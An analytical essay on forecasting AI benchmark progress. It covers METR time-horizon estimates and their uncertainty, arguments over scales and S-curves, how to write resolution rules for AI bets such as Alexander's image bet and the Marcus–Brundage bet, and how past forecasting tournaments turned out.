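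The intervals therefore become wide and lopsided. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR left out its public tasks, the estimate fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, and a few machine-learning research tasks accounted for almost all of the drop. Anthropic said that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the model was simply good at that kind of work.

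By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It reported the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Opus 4.6, which had come out about two months earlier, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Plotting Mythos Preview at exactly 16 hours would show a rise of only a third, but relative to the 12-hour estimate, the interval allows anything from a decline to more than two doublings.

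Errors in the human times for the longest tasks add to the difficulty. METR estimates that 80% of the times its experts gave are within a factor of four of the true time. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose times are too high, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest systems. Counting every task longer than 8 hours as 8 hours reduced recent horizons by 10–15%. A statistical correction for the noise suggested a reduction of about 30% for the best systems, with a plausible range of zero to 60%.

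Other benchmarks can help to fill the gap. Ho and colleagues matched their capability index to METR's horizons and obtained, in minutes,

$$h = e^{3.69C-4.58}$$

The equation accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizons. At 0.55 units a year, it implies that the horizon doubles about every four months, although the paper's main text gives about five. Donahue (2026) fitted a similar relationship to 14 reasoning models and predicted a horizon of roughly 16 hours for Mythos before METR tested it. METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" is consistent with that prediction but can't confirm it, because the suite could barely distinguish 16 hours from 50. Both methods assume that the relationship continues beyond the models used to fit it.

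### METR's second suite

METR released its second suite on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR extended the range with tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially on the new plot.

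Human time is still the measure of difficulty, but for very long tasks it has to be estimated, since few people will spend weeks on a test. Random errors in the estimates partly cancel out when averaged. At the level of noise that METR found in its earlier estimates, a typical error is nearly threefold on one task but only about 26% on the average of 20. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the estimates share. If experts tend to overestimate month-long projects by a factor of two but judge day-long ones correctly, the strongest systems will seem to have gained an extra doubling.

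METR also added more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. These tasks cover judgment, which automatic scoring tends to miss. But a score of zero, at the opposite extreme from a saturated test, can't show whether models are getting closer to a useful design, so it gives no rate of progress to extrapolate.

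### Do the scales have equal units?

A straight line on a chart shows steady progress only if each step up the vertical axis represents the same amount of improvement. Degrees Celsius are equal steps in this sense, because each extra degree is the same amount hotter. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so we can't say whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down.

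Suppose an index gives four successive models scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Raising *e* to the power of each score gives a second index of 2.7, 7.4, 20 and 55, and taking logarithms of the original scores gives a third of 0, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.39. All three rank the models identically, but progress is steady on the first, accelerating on the second and slowing on the third. The Rosetta Stone settles on one scale only by assuming a particular S-curve, which defines equal gains as equal changes in log odds.

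Costa compared six systems' scores on MMLU and the newer, harder MMLU-Pro, and found that whether the differences between systems were larger on MMLU-Pro depended on the scale. On log odds, the slope linking the tests was 0.976, so the differences were about the same size on both. The slope was 1.312 with raw percentages and 1.984 with logarithms of the percentages, so on those scales the differences were larger on MMLU-Pro.

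Human time seems less arbitrary, but equal ratios of time need not be equal steps in difficulty for a machine. Nguyen and Fithian used data on which AI systems solved each METR task to estimate the task's difficulty, then compared that with the human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises.

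The relationship also differs between kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, though price should roughly track the hours needed.

There are two good replies to Lewis. The first is that Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability directly, without converting it into time. After they rescaled the abilities to match METR's units, the chart was almost identical to METR's, so the flat stretch had distorted the overall trend very little. Because the ability scale still depends on an assumed S-curve, this doesn't establish that its units are equal, but it shows that the trend doesn't come merely from measuring difficulty in minutes.

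The other reply is that many forecasts don't need equal units. "A model will have a 50% horizon of at least 100 hours on this suite by June 2028" is true or false regardless of whether the step from 50 to 100 hours matches the step from 5 to 10. A forecaster can extend the line because it has been straight so far, as long as the tasks and the method stay the same. The objection matters much more for claims that AI has become "twice as capable", or that progress in general has accelerated, because those depend on the size of each step.

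### Exponential or S-shaped growth

Even when forecasters agree on a scale, they can reach different forecasts from the same data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. On their curve, growth was fastest on 6 June 2025 and slowed after that. The curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

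That comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 20 minutes adds 400 to the sum of squared errors. Predicting 2 minutes for an early model whose real horizon was 2 seconds adds less than 4, even though the prediction is 60 times too high. Their measure therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two, and Ge and colleagues compared the curves on models they had already seen. They acknowledge that the two curves are not directly comparable.

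Later models soon passed the curve's ceiling. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its maximum at the point of fastest growth. Leading models released around June 2025 had horizons of about 95 to 110 minutes on version 1.0, so the maximum must have been roughly three to four hours. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, exceeds that maximum, and the change of version is too small to explain the difference.

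Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. Part of their argument holds even though the curve failed. They suggest that overall capability is the product of separate technologies, each with its own S-curve. In their second model, the underlying language models improved fastest in November 2024, just after reasoning models had begun a new rise. A series of such advances can look exponential for years, but only if each new one arrives before the last levels off. Whether the trend continues then depends on future inventions, which can't be predicted from past horizons.

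METR replies that it has seen no sign of the growth slowing, and that fitting an S-curve to its early part gives wildly different ceilings after small changes in the data. The mathematics supports the second point. On an S-curve with ceiling *K*, the growth rate at horizon *h* is

$$\text{growth rate} = r\left(1-\frac{h}{K}\right)$$

where *r* is the rate at the start. When the horizon has reached 10% of its ceiling, it is still growing at 90% of the original rate, so a doubling time of 7 months has lengthened only to about 7.8. METR's estimates are too uncertain to detect a change that small, even though the horizon would have room for only one more tenfold rise.

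## Writing the rule that settles a forecast

The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes nine predictions for the next 12 months, the last being "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?") that the report doesn't define AGI, so there is no agreed way to tell whether the prediction has come true. LEAP, a panel of experts and top forecasters, defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median date was 2050. Because the two forecasts may be about different things, the 23-year gap between them may not reflect a disagreement about timing.

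A forecast about a benchmark is easier to pin down, provided that its resolution criteria cover eight matters:

- *System.* Say whether an unreleased model counts, and whether several models may work together.
- *Date.* A model finished in December may not have a published score until March. Say which of the two has to happen by the deadline.
- *Test version.* In the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction-market question about 2025, traders disagreed over whether a gold-medal score on the 2024 paper would count.
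- *Grader.* Name the people or the model that will grade the answers, and the rubric.
- *Threshold.* Give the score, and say whether one run is enough and what happens if the result is within the margin of error.
- *Budget.* Limit the attempts, the money and the human help.
- *Who decides.* Name a judge for disputes, and a substitute.
- *What happens if the test disappears.* Name a successor test, or agree to call the forecast void. A survey of forecasts for 2025 lost a question when the category it asked about ceased to exist.

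Voiding a forecast often favours the pessimist, even though it seems neutral. Developers tend to stop reporting a test once models do well on it, so the optimist gets no credit for a prediction that was about to come true. A fairer rule would let a neutral tester run the old test once more.

### Alexander's image bet

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI would master *compositionality* in images within three years. Compositionality means putting the parts of a picture together as the prompt describes. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image model, tended to include all the parts but combine them wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut.

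Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, the bettors would give five prompts to the best image model available, as chosen by Alexander. Besides the astronaut and the fox, the prompts described a raven with a key in its mouth, a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. The model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, on at least three prompts, at least one picture was correct "in every particular". The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

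These terms cover most of the eight matters, but they are strict about details and generous about attempts. Suppose a model draws only one picture in ten correctly. Its chance of at least one success in ten tries is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

and its chance of succeeding on at least three of the five prompts is about 77%. A model could therefore win the bet for Alexander while getting most of its pictures wrong, which few people would call mastery.

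Three months later, Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* declared victory. In Alexander's view, Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots. He accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer because he thought the substitution had made farmers harder to draw.

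Many readers disagreed, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best cat picture, but they split five to five on the best llama, partly because the object near its tail looked more like a globe than a bell. None saw a farmer or a cathedral in the basketball pictures. Surge AI concluded that only the cat clearly met the terms, and Alexander agreed to wait. Some raters also noticed that in "a robot in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat", the robot could be wearing the hat. The original prompt, with a man instead of a robot, has the same ambiguity.

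| Date of pictures or review | Model | Judged by | Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5 of 5 |

The January 2024 verdict also settled a prediction market, where traders had put a 62% chance on Alexander winning by the end of 2023. Some traders reacted angrily. By December 2024 Alexander could no longer reach Edwin Chen, who had run the earlier reviews for Surge AI, so he let the bet run until its end date. The original terms set a test on 1 June 2025 and did not provide for an early win, so he didn't need to do anything else.

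On that day GPT-4o got all five prompts right. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, but had to use some judgment about the basketball, which was not quite red. Gwern allowed it because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

Vitor conceded too, but complained about Alexander's behaviour. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander had changed the terms to suit the models' limitations, claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and later claimed victory again, all without consulting Vitor. Alexander accepted the criticism and apologised. His settlement post had said that "we agreed" to let robots stand in for people, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint. A written rule requiring both bettors to approve any change would have prevented this dispute.

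Gary Marcus raises a different objection in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepts that Alexander won the bet but denies that this shows AI has mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Marcus also asked GPT-4o for a stage with five characters, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and the model failed four times in a row.

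Alexander replied that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of similar difficulty. Marcus's own article includes one, which shows a scientist in a nightclub balancing a red basketball on a blue frisbee. So contamination probably doesn't explain the result. But Marcus is right that five prompts can't establish mastery, and Alexander's settlement post included a harder prompt that GPT-4o got wrong.

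The simplest remedy is to write new prompts on the day of the test, since nobody can train on questions that don't exist yet. *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs*, another prediction-market question, takes this approach. It resolves "yes" if Marcus, or someone in his role, can find three very obvious questions that an average teenager could answer and a leading chatbot fails at least half the time. But the rule doesn't limit how many questions Marcus may try. Someone who tried 10,000 could probably find three failures even if the chatbot answered 99.9% of such questions reliably.

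### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. The researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was far too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet that AI would reach no more than one of them by a given date. Months later, Barnett reviewed the list and was shocked by how poor most of the predictions were.

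| Milestone | Barnett's later assessment |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | Guessing alone earns 25%, and scores were rising fast |
| A training run using over 10³⁰ operations, or hardware worth $1 billion | The existing trend would get there in about three and a half years |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
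| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | The difficulty may have been exaggerated |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at near-human speed | Probably still a sound prediction |
| Tesla cars that make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

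The rules for judging these milestones were unusually exact. To price a training run, the bettors would take the lowest current rate from three cloud providers and adjust it for falling hardware costs. If they disagreed about whether the robot qualified, they would email the paper or video's first author to ask.

Some of the exact rules could still have caused problems. One excluded any result where the training data included some of the test examples. Taken literally, that could have ruled out almost every model trained on the open web. The MMLU milestone needed a public document with a score for each of 57 subjects. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% across them in March 2023, but an average that high can include several subjects below 80%. As developers lose interest in MMLU, they might never publish the detailed results, however good the models become.

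The thresholds were a bigger mistake. Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult, and on a best score of 6.9%. After a new model did much better, Barnett downloaded the problems and found that some were simple enough for an ordinary mathematics website. The 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, an old and fairly small model, so it was weak evidence that the test was hard. If Barnett had spent an hour reading the problems before making the offer, the threshold would probably have been different.

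The odds also mattered. One taker, Tomás B., accepted an even bet of $500 that AI would reach at least two milestones by January 2026. Another, Nathan Helm-Burger, risked $1,500 to win $500 if it did so by January 2030. To break even on the 2030 bet, Helm-Burger needed the probability *q* of at least two milestones to satisfy

$$500q = 1500(1-q), \qquad q = 0.75$$

One commenter objected that the offer therefore didn't contradict the original post, since a person could give dangerous AI a 30% chance by 2029 and still sensibly refuse a bet that required the milestones to be 75% likely. Barnett replied that the milestones were much easier than AGI, so anyone who took the post seriously should think them far more likely than 30%. That reply is reasonable, but it depends on how the milestones relate to AGI, which was part of the dispute. Barnett thought the 2030 bet would probably lose, but took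 it because the odds were favorable.

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December 2023, years before either deadline. Barnett didn't think the bet was formally lost yet, but expected any win to rest on a technicality. One of the takers accepted early payment while reserving the right to return it if progress turned out slower than expected. AI has since passed the benchmark and mathematics milestones. The robot and Tesla milestones were still unmet when forum members looked back about three years after the original offer.

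Barnett clearly lost the bet, but it is less clear what the bet settled. Over about two years, Barnett's median date for AI that does very well on college exams moved from around 2030 to 2025, and the median date for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047. Even after this large change, Barnett still expected such AI much later than the original post predicted. Barnett has always held that AI can do well on a handful of benchmarks long before it reshapes the economy.

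### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

Four are tasks they would expect of ordinary adults: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing a short biography or obituary without making anything up, and learning almost any new video game. Two need an expert's skill: writing legal briefs without made-up cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other four are at the limit of human ability. AI would have to write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays, make Nobel-caliber discoveries, and convert published mathematical proofs into a form a program can check. If AI managed all six easier tasks, Brundage would still need two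 of the hardest four.

*Miles Brundage*, a page in an index to Astral Codex Ten, quotes Alexander's complaint that Brundage let Marcus off too easily. Alexander objected that Marcus often describes modern AI as mostly hype, yet could win this bet even if AI did nearly everything short of prize-winning work. Both bettors agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Brundage would lose with seven, although that would also be impressive.

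Marcus and Brundage are in effect betting at even odds over who directs $22,000 to charity. Marcus staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000, but both have promised to donate their money whatever happens, and the winner chooses where both donations go. Brundage can therefore break even without the confidence of about 91% that 10-to-1 stakes would normally require.

A panel agreed on by both bettors will decide the outcome, and its members may consult anyone and take months to reach a verdict. The panel must apply a *feasibility clause*, under which a task counts if AI could do it at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried. This avoids penalising Brundage because a task has no commercial value, but the judges may have to rule on a system that doesn't exist. They must also decide how much tailoring is acceptable, since ten completely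 separate systems would not count.

The bettors have already amended the mathematics task, which originally covered arbitrary proofs from the literature, after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. A proof can cite other papers, which cite others in turn, so formalising one proof could mean formalising a whole field. Under the new version, a proof may rely only on results that are already in a formal library or that someone could connect to one by reading at most *N* further pages. The published terms still list *N* as "TBA". The AI must formalise 20 such papers from different areas and get all 20 right. A system with an independent 95% chance of success on each paper would do so only 36% of the time.

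Litt made a separate bet that AI could not write a paper good enough for a prestigious mathematics journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August 2026 that Litt had conceded.

The Marcus–Brundage bet is still open. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning, in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the bet's ten tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. In the summer of 2026, he wrote in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that he would be surprised if Astra managed five. By early September he was saying that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten, according to gleem in the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*.

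That last statement is one bettor's opinion, and there is evidence on the other side. The best models now do very well on the games in ARC-AGI-3, though "almost any new video game" covers many more games. Marcus's colleague Ernest Davis, who first framed the mathematics task, said in the summer that formalising proofs was not close to being solved. AI mathematics has advanced so quickly since then that his assessment may be out of date.

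Opinions differ most sharply on whether AI can read a novel and reliably answer questions about it. Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance that it would be able to before 2030, but according to Marcus, no AI had managed it by September 2026. An agreed test would help, because the only terms are that AI must "reliably answer questions" about plot, character, conflicts and motivations, and go beyond the literal text in ways that would be clear to ordinary people.

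### Turning the novel task into a test

The task requires new novels and forbids using reviews, so the organisers could borrow 20 manuscripts that mainstream publishers have accepted but not yet published. No model could have trained on the books or on anything written about them. The organisers would give the system the full text and turn off web search. The company would have to delete the text afterwards, as ARC Prize requires for its semi-private puzzles.

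Writers then draft 15 questions on each novel, and ten ordinary readers answer them in their own words after finishing the book. The organisers include a question if at least eight give essentially the same answer. Suppose a question asks why a character burns a letter without opening it. It is included if nine readers say that she recognised her son's handwriting and wasn't ready to forgive him, but not if five say that and the other five say she was protecting him from the police.

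Leaving out ambiguous questions usually makes a reading test too literal. It is justified here because the bet's task covers only what would be clear to ordinary people. The organisers can make the test less literal by requiring at least five of the ten questions on each novel to need inference. If removing ambiguous questions leaves fewer than five of these, the writers have to draft more.

Ten readers may seem excessive, but five would let through many more disputed questions:

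| Share of all readers who favour the commonest answer | Chance of admission if 4 of 5 must agree | Chance of admission if 8 of 10 must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 93% |
| 60% | 34% | 17% |

The human baseline should come from a new group of readers, because the first group's agreement determined which questions were included, and its members would therefore look unusually accurate. Five new readers for each novel would answer the ten questions with the book open, as the system does, and the baseline would be their average score. If that average fell below 90%, the threshold would be higher than ordinary people can manage, so the rule should lower it to the average. The examples below assume that the new readers average 93% and the threshold stays at 90%.

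Paying 15 people to read each of 20 novels and answer the questions would cost about $52,500 at $25 an hour. A 90,000-word novel takes about six hours to read at 250 words a minute, and the questions might take another hour, so the total would be 2,100 hours.

People then grade the system's answers mixed with the new readers' answers, without knowing which are which. The strict score rejects an answer that gives the right motive but adds an unsupported detail. That score should decide the bet, because the terms introduce the novel task as similar to the film task, which rules out making up anything that didn't happen.

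### How precise the score would be

Answers about the same novel are not independent, since a system that confuses two brothers early in the story will probably get several questions wrong. Let *m* be the number of questions on each novel, *n* the total number of questions and *ρ* the correlation between answers about the same novel. The standard error becomes

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

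The term in square brackets is needed because each answer shares a novel with *m* − 1 others, and each of those adds *ρ* times the variance of a single answer. With ten questions per novel and a correlation of 0.2, the term is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. At a score of 90%, the 95% margin is then about 7 points, instead of the 4 that independent answers would give.

Asking more questions about the same novels hardly helps:

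| Novels | Questions on each | Total questions | 95% margin at a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | ±7.0 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | ±6.1 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | ±5.6 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | ±4.9 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±4.2 |

Forty novels with five questions each give a more precise score than 20 novels with 50 each, but they take roughly twice as long to read, and reading is most of the cost.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, but the tester can estimate the standard error without knowing it, by calculating the system's score on each novel and dividing the standard deviation of the 20 scores by √20. If the standard deviation is 16 points, the standard error is about 3.6 points and the margin is again about 7.

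### Which results would settle the task

A cautious rule would count the task as achieved if the whole 95% interval around the strict score is at or above 90%. It would count the task as not achieved if the whole interval around the lenient score is below 90%. With a correlation of 0.2, four possible results would come out as follows:

| Strict score (95% interval) | Lenient score (95% interval) | Verdict |
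|---|---|---|
| 97% (93–100%) | 98% (95–100%) | Achieved |
| 92% (86–98%) | 95% (90–100%) | Not settled, because the true strict score could be below 90% |
| 88% (80–96%) | 94% (88–100%) | Not settled, and the debatable answers matter too |
| 72% (62–82%) | 78% (68–88%) | Not achieved |

For a clear pass, the system needs at least 191 strictly correct answers out of 200, though 187 would be enough if answers were independent. It clearly fails only if it gets 161 or fewer correct even under lenient grading. Many plausible results meet neither condition.

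The organisers should prepare a second set of 20 novels so that the bet can be settled if the first result is unclear, and use it only in that case. The system then passes if its strict score on all 40 novels is at least 90%. This rule can still give the wrong result, because a system with a true accuracy of 86% would reach 90% on 40 novels about 8% of the time. With a simple 90% cut-off on the first 20 novels, the same system would pass about 16% of the time.

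Under the feasibility clause, a pass shows that the task is feasible, but a system that fails may only have needed more preparation. Entrants should therefore be able to spend the $1 million and ten person-weeks adapting their systems on other novels before the test. Each should then get one official run, because a company that could keep trying would eventually pass by luck.

A full rule could read:

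| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| System | One AI system, with no human help during the test. Unreleased systems count if the organisers can run them |
| Date | Entrants submit the exact version by 31 December 2027, and the organisers publish the results by 31 March 2028 |
| Test version | Version 1, with 20 novels and 200 questions, plus a reserve set of the same size |
| Grader | Two people grade each answer without knowing its source, and a third resolves disagreements |
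| Threshold | 90%, or the new readers' average if that is lower, applied as described above |
| Budget | $1 million and ten person-weeks of preparation, then one run on each set |
| Who decides | Three named judges and one named substitute |
| If the test disappears | If a manuscript leaks or a publisher withdraws it, a novel from the reserve set replaces it. If fewer than 15 novels remain, the judges decide |

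Even a clear pass would settle only one of the ten tasks, and Brundage would need seven more passes. After a clear failure, he could lose only one more task and still win.

### Exact rules and judges' discretion

The main advantage of an exact rule is that a bettor can check the result without trusting anyone. Barnett and Besiroglu could say in advance what score on MATH would count, and nobody needed to decide whether a model was "good at mathematics". But an exact rule also makes the bettors' mistakes binding. They chose a test that was easier than they believed, and no judge could replace it with a harder one. They conceded before the rule required it, which worked only because they cared more about the original disagreement than about the money.

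Precise wording doesn't remove the need for judgment either. Ten people applying the standard "correct in every particular" split evenly over a llama's bell. The novel test has the same weakness, since someone has to decide whether eight readers gave "essentially the same" answer.

Discretion lets judges consider what the forecast was meant to test. The panel for the Marcus–Brundage bet could refuse to count a system built to pass one narrow test, or accept an obvious success that missed a technical condition. Discretion also helps when a criterion has no sensible numerical threshold, such as whether a book is worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. But the losing side can blame the judges. Marcus and Brundage have to agree on the panel, and their terms don't say what happens if they can't, or how a split panel should decide.

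Forecasters also have to predict what the judges will do. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will be able to do a task by the deadline. If the judges would accept it 85% of the time when it can and 10% of the time when it can't, the chance of a "yes" verdict is

$$0.80 \times 0.85 + 0.20 \times 0.10 = 0.70$$

A market price of 70% could therefore come from someone who is quite confident about AI but less confident about the panel. The 17% that Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage may partly reflect such doubts, especially about the three prizes.

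Most benchmark forecasts work best with an exact rule and a short list of questions left to judges. In the novel test, these could be whether two answers mean the same thing, whether a system had seen a manuscript before, and whether its preparation stayed within the budget. The judges should rule on each question in writing before they learn the total score, so they can't work backwards from the result they want.

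The bettors could also rehearse the grading by giving the judges 20 answers from existing systems to grade independently. If the judges disagree on five of them, the bettors can rewrite the rule while neither bettor knows who would benefit. Alexander and Vitor could have done this in June 2022 with the DALL-E 2 pictures, and might have learned how closely a robot had to resemble a farmer to count as one.

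## How benchmark forecasts have turned out

A bet between two people gives only one result. Tournaments and surveys collect many forecasts on many questions, so they give a better idea of how accurate forecasters are and in which direction they err. Few have run long enough to be scored, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

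### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley whose group had released the MATH test, offered prizes to forecasters on the platform Hypermind. They had to predict the best scores on four tests at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. The first results came in ten months later:

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
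| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool a model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecast for MATH was 12.7%, but Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the forecast resolved. If Google had published a day later, the forecast would have been slightly too high instead of far too low. The forecasters would still have underestimated how soon models would reach 50%, which they didn't expect until 2025.

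Steinhardt then registered forecasts for June 2023, when the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that both results were near the middle of Steinhardt's distributions, and that the Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did worst. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining the methods of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

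Steinhardt listed specific ways scores could rise, such as larger models and better prompts, and estimated the gain from each. Most of the improvements listed for MATH happened, but Steinhardt had forgotten that new models would also train on more data and could be worse than old ones in some respects. Two tests are too few to show that this method is reliable, but it at least makes a forecaster check what is already possible.

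### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were *superforecasters*, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the results models reached:

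| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, the test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave the three results probabilities 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2 times as high as the other group did. If the results were independent yes-or-no questions, together they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 17 to 1. But they were far from independent because better language models raised all three scores, so the evidence that the experts understood AI better is closer to what one question would provide.

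The superforecasters had been even more pessimistic at first. In the opening round, they gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Steinhardt says this was because they did not foresee Minerva. They raised their forecasts in the final round, after some participants cited Steinhardt's results as a warning against underestimating progress.

*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* points to a likely reason for the low forecasts. Superforecasters expected AI spending to grow by about 6–11% a year, whereas Epoch AI estimated 34–91%. Over two years, spending would grow at most 1.2-fold at the superforecasters' rates, compared with 1.8-fold to 3.7-fold at Epoch AI's. Superforecasters also expected algorithms to improve more slowly than Epoch AI did. Both expectations would lead them to expect slower gains in test scores.

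The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50–4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

Individual participants did no better than two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The questions covered nuclear weapons and climate as well as AI, and many concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. These results are a good reason to start from a trend, but assuming no change would have produced very inaccurate forecasts for MATH.

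### AI Digest's survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers and followers to forecast the coming year. The 421 people who answered leaned towards fast progress. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
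|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of a strong human solution.

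The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. These errors offset each other in the combined median.

The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, where forecasters expected only about half of the rise that occurred on the log-odds scale. Few of those who explained their answers had extended the existing trend. Many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because doing so would attract scrutiny, but Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 32 of the 39 tasks it ran.

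The forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI found slightly puzzling. It doubted that faulty tasks had held scores down, since earlier checks suggested an error rate of 5–10%. OpenAI's later audit makes faulty tasks a more plausible explanation, because the median forecast of 88% was above the 83.6% ceiling that the audit suggests for honest scores.

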